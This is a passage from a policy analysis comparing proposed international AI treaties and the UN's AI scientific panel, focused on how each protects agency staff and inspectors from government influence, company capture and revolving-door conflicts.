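The book version is much better for staff independence, mainly because the agency would keep what it learned about companies. Its Director-General would be easier to remove, though. A recall needs a two-thirds majority, and the draft does not specify whether that means two thirds of all 15 members or of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so if only those voting count, seven states could dismiss the Director-General, again without a stated reason.

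Both versions also put government representatives inside the secretariat. Every member state would send one to the Research Controls division, which would decide which research to forbid. With as many member states as the OPCW, the division would have 193 representatives. From the first day they would have more power than the staff whom governments lent to the UN for free, a practice the UN restricted in 1997, because reclassifying a training method could close a company's research programme. Neither version would stop a government from sending an intelligence officer or an engineer on leave from one of its labs.

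Government representatives could be useful as advisers, because governments will have to enforce the bans at home and should be able to object to unworkable ones. They could sit on a committee outside the secretariat and give written advice, while the agency's own staff drafted the decision.

The notes to the book version contain the only general description of who the staff would be, "diplomats and technical experts from signatory countries". The notes also acknowledge that states might doubt the agency's independence from its most powerful members, and suggest starting instead with an arrangement between two powers. Scher and colleagues took up that suggestion. They did not adopt a third option, keeping the international agency and writing rules to make its independence more credible.

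### The sentence the drafters left out

Each version of MIRI's draft has a footnote citing the non-instruction clause's home in the IAEA's staff article, paragraph F of Article VII. But the drafters quote only that paragraph's duty to keep industrial secrets, which they mention to argue that confidentiality has not stopped the IAEA from publishing detailed reports.

The book version took the names and structure of its three governing bodies from the OPCW but left out the clause that protects OPCW staff by banning outside instructions. That clause, which helped Bustani win his case, is in Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the same article that sets up the OPCW's three bodies.

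Both drafts may lack a staff clause simply because they follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty in many places. That treaty has no such clause because it assigned inspections to the IAEA, which already existed and had one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that an AI treaty, by contrast, has to create its own agency. It also warns that its authors are not well versed in international law, and it leaves most details to annexes that they did not write in full.

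Some staff rules could safely go in an annex or in later regulations. The IAEA put its contract limits, disciplinary procedures and the wording of the oath in staff regulations, and an AI agency would want to change its limits on shareholdings more often than governments can amend a treaty. But the agency's regulations cannot bind its member states, so the treaty needs to include their promise not to influence the staff, their duty to prosecute former officials who sell secrets, any ban on labs hiring former inspectors, and the limits on removing the Director-General.

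Neither draft forbids agency staff to take orders from a government, and this weakens one of the best parts of both, the protection for whistleblowers. The protection covers public officials, contractors and company employees, and offers asylum to them and their families. It also cancels any contract that would silence them, such as an exit agreement that forbids a former lab employee to criticise the company. But it applies only to reports of treaty violations or of activities that risk human extinction. An agency official who reported that her supervisor was taking orders from a ministry would therefore not be covered.

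### The case for openly national inspectors

The main argument for using national inspectors is that the United States and China would each trust their own people. An American president deciding whether China was cheating would probably give more weight to a reassuring report from an American who had inspected the data centre than to one from an international official he didn't know. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on verification based on their own analysis, and want to provide it while "sacrificing the smallest amount of autonomy".

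They cite the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow as precedents. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two countries inspected each other, without an international inspectorate. Soviet inspectors lived near a former missile plant in Utah, and American inspectors lived near one at Votkinsk in Russia. They could watch the gates, weigh lorries large enough to carry a missile, and in some cases X-ray them, but they could not enter the plant.

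The United States and the Soviet Union could each assume that the other's inspectors reported to intelligence services, and could plan for it. Spying damaged UNSCOM so badly because its inspectors were supposed to be working for the United Nations, whereas Soviet inspectors in Utah openly worked for their own government. Using national inspectors also avoids the dispute over who clears staff to see secrets, since each government clears its own. Inspections could start quickly, with people governments already employ.

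Requiring both signatures also gives some protection against capture by companies. An American inspector might be too lenient with an American lab, but the Chinese inspector would have no reason to be. If each missed one dangerous run in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both. But there would be more false alarms. If each wrongly refused one safe run in ten, 19 in every hundred safe runs would be blocked. MIRI would probably accept that, since it regards current progress as far too fast, but a company would not if the inspector's last employer had been a customer of its foreign competitor.

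The calculation assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are independent. But they would use the same list of permitted methods and the same monitoring equipment, so if the list wrongly included a harmful method, both would miss it.

### The case against

Third states would have no neutral source of information. Suppose a Brazilian company wants to train a medical model that falls below the absolute limit. The Chinese inspector approves, but the American refuses, claiming the code contains a method not on the list. Brazil can raise a concern under Article XI and should receive a clarification within five days. If that fails, it can go to the Executive Council, where the United States would have to agree to overrule its own inspector. Under the book version, Brazil could appeal an excessive delay to the agency's head or to a council on which it might have a seat.

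The United States and China could also be too lenient with each other. They lead in AI and would like to keep their lead, so both would benefit from approving each other's training runs and being strict with everyone else. They could do this without making a deal, by readily approving runs in Texas and Guangdong and long delaying those in Paris and Bangalore. Only American and Chinese inspectors would know whether the delays had a technical reason.

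The problem becomes serious when the evidence is used to justify force. Article XII of both MIRI drafts permits a member state to sabotage, seize or bomb computing facilities as a last resort if there is "credible evidence" of forbidden development. The other members agree not to treat a proportionate attack as an act of aggression. Under the draft with a two-member council, the other members would have to take the attacker's evidence largely on trust. The council would review the attack afterwards, but it acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. In the book version, 15 states review the attack and report to the whole membership.

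In 2003 the IAEA found that the Niger papers were not authentic. The finding did not stop the invasion of Iraq, but it gave other governments a reason to refuse their support. Those governments would not have had the finding if only interested governments had done the inspecting.

Argentina and Brazil found a workable way to combine inspections by a rival with inspections by an international body. In 1991 the two countries, which had been worried by each other's nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency, ABACC, to verify that they were using nuclear material peacefully. Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. The IAEA also inspects in both countries, under an agreement with them and ABACC, which gives other countries a separate check.

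An AI treaty could copy this by sending an American inspector, a Chinese inspector and an agency inspector to each large training site. Each would write a separate finding, and the agency would publish a summary of all three. The agency's inspector could break a tie about whether a run may start, which would solve Brazil's problem. She would need all the protections that the MIRI drafts omit, because both governments would have a strong incentive to influence her deciding vote.

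ABACC's model has limits for AI because its inspectors count material that neither country particularly wants to copy, while an inspector who reads training code learns how to build a competitor's product. Argentina and Brazil had also decided to stop competing before they began to inspect each other, and the United States and China have made no such decision.

### A draft that postpones the agency, and one that seats the companies

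*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains the least about staff. Miotti, who then worked at Conjecture, an AI company, proposed banning systems above 10²⁴ operations, the threshold MIRI later chose. States would promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency and a procedure for independent evaluators to investigate within their borders. The draft does not define "independent".

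Leaving the agency until later might make the ban easier to sign. But the draft does settle the agency's duties, and these create a conflict that staff rules alone could not fix. The agency would enforce the ban and also research very powerful AI systems to learn how to control them. It could then lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. So the researchers who most wanted to build such a system would work for the organisation that decided whether they could.

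The United States once had a similar arrangement for nuclear power, with the Atomic Energy Commission both promoting and regulating the industry. Critics persuaded Congress to abolish the commission in 1974 and move its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI agency with a research arm could at least require staff to wait several years before moving between the research side and the panel that advises on lifting the ban.

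Bayer, an academic in Budapest, proposes in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* that the European Union start a body in which states, companies, researchers and civil society groups have equal representation. It would license the interfaces through which customers use powerful models and strike off those who broke its rules. Companies would help regulate these interfaces but could not define the categories of risk on their own.

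She discusses capture more openly than the other drafters, and lists dominance by powerful states and leading AI companies among the dangers. Her remedies are public records of decisions and of who influenced them, rotating seats, open nominations to working groups, public comment and a right of appeal. These apply to the members, and her draft sets no rules for the staff who would decide whether to license a company's interface.

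Copying Article VII would not be enough in such an organisation, because a company with a seat would no longer be an outside source. Staff could properly receive its instructions through the governing body, as IAEA staff do from member states. Companies could also form a majority even if each group had an equal share of seats. In a body of 40 seats, with ten for each group, they would need 11 allies, such as six researchers and five civil society groups that relied on lab funding.

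ICANN, which manages internet domain names and is one of Bayer's models, has already had a revolving-door problem. In June 2011 its board approved a programme to sell new domain endings. The chair, Peter Dengate Thrush, left the board days later and soon became executive chairman of a company that planned to apply for some of them. That December ICANN barred directors from working for a company for 12 months after approving its application. A licensing body for AI could adopt that rule before its first decision and extend it to staff.

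### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest thing to an international AI body with conflict-of-interest rules. Its 40 members assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities in an annual report, which governments discuss at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel does not carry out inspections. Under General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025, members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not formally represent a government or an employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

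The Secretary-General proposed the panel's members after an open call that attracted more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation objected to the panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate. The procedure is better protected than many UN appointments because one government could not block a scientist it disliked, whereas choosing the head of MIRI's technical body would require the consent of both the United States and China.

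The panel's limits on its members are weaker for ties to companies. The cap on affiliations treats an AI company like a university, so five companies could have supplied two members each, or a quarter of the panel, without breaking it. The resolution does not require members to sell shares, and the cap counts members only by their main employer, even if they own shares in an AI company or their laboratory depends on its grants. Disclosure might reveal those interests, but the resolution does not specify when an interest should exclude a member from drafting a chapter.

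A better rule would limit the number of members with industry ties, for example to eight of the 40, and define ties to include shares, consulting fees and research grants. A limit that counted only current employees would be easy to meet and would miss most financial ties. A very broad definition might exclude many of the computer scientists who understand frontier models, as it would for an inspectorate. But the panel can be stricter than an inspectorate because it can invite lab scientists to give evidence or review a draft without giving them a vote on the text.

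The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy only in 2011, 23 years after it was founded and a year after an outside review criticised the lack of one. The policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strong opinion, which is useful for AI. A scientist who has argued publicly that AI may kill everyone has a bias, which a panel can balance by adding someone who disagrees. But a scientist who would lose money if the panel reached that conclusion has a conflict of interest, and adding a shareholder in a different lab would not balance it.

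The panel's secretariat is made up of UN staff, so Article 100 of the UN Charter binds them. Under the resolution, their support is expected to come from existing resources. If the panel's work grew faster than its budget, the secretariat could be tempted to accept free staff from governments, as the UN did in the 1990s.

National AI institutes have the fullest set of rules because civil service rules cover their staff. But those rules protect the national interest. American officials swear to support and defend the US Constitution, and British officials must serve the government of the day. If an international AI agency borrowed testers from these institutes, it could not rely on the testers' existing obligations to keep them loyal to the agency.

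| Draft or body | Oath or loyalty | Loans | Intelligence | Finances | Rotation or fixed terms | Later jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | None; inspectors represent the United States or China | No limits; the two powers supply inspectors and auditors | The agency must give both powers all its information | None | Head only: four years, renewable once | None |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | None | No limits; every state supplies a representative to the research division | The agency receives tips and keeps data on declared runs unless it finds a violation | None | Head only: four years, renewable once | None |
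| Miotti | Left to later talks | Left to later talks | States share information; agency rules left to later talks | Left to later talks | Left to later talks | Left to later talks |
| Bayer | None; companies are members | None | None | None for staff; public records of members' influence | Rotating seats for members, not staff | None |
| UN scientific panel | Members serve in a personal capacity | Members may keep their outside jobs | No inspections, so no special rule | Disclosure | Three-year terms | None |
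| British AI institute | Duty to the British government | Companies may lend staff | Belongs to the same government as the intelligence services | Declaration of relevant shares; managers decide what follows | No special rule for testers | Some leavers need permission for up to two years |
| American AI institute | Oath to the US Constitution | Universities, certain nonprofits and other governments may lend staff; companies may not | Belongs to the same government as the intelligence services | Criminal ban on decisions that affect an official's own finances, with exemptions | Loans end after four years at most | Limits on representing a new employer to the government |
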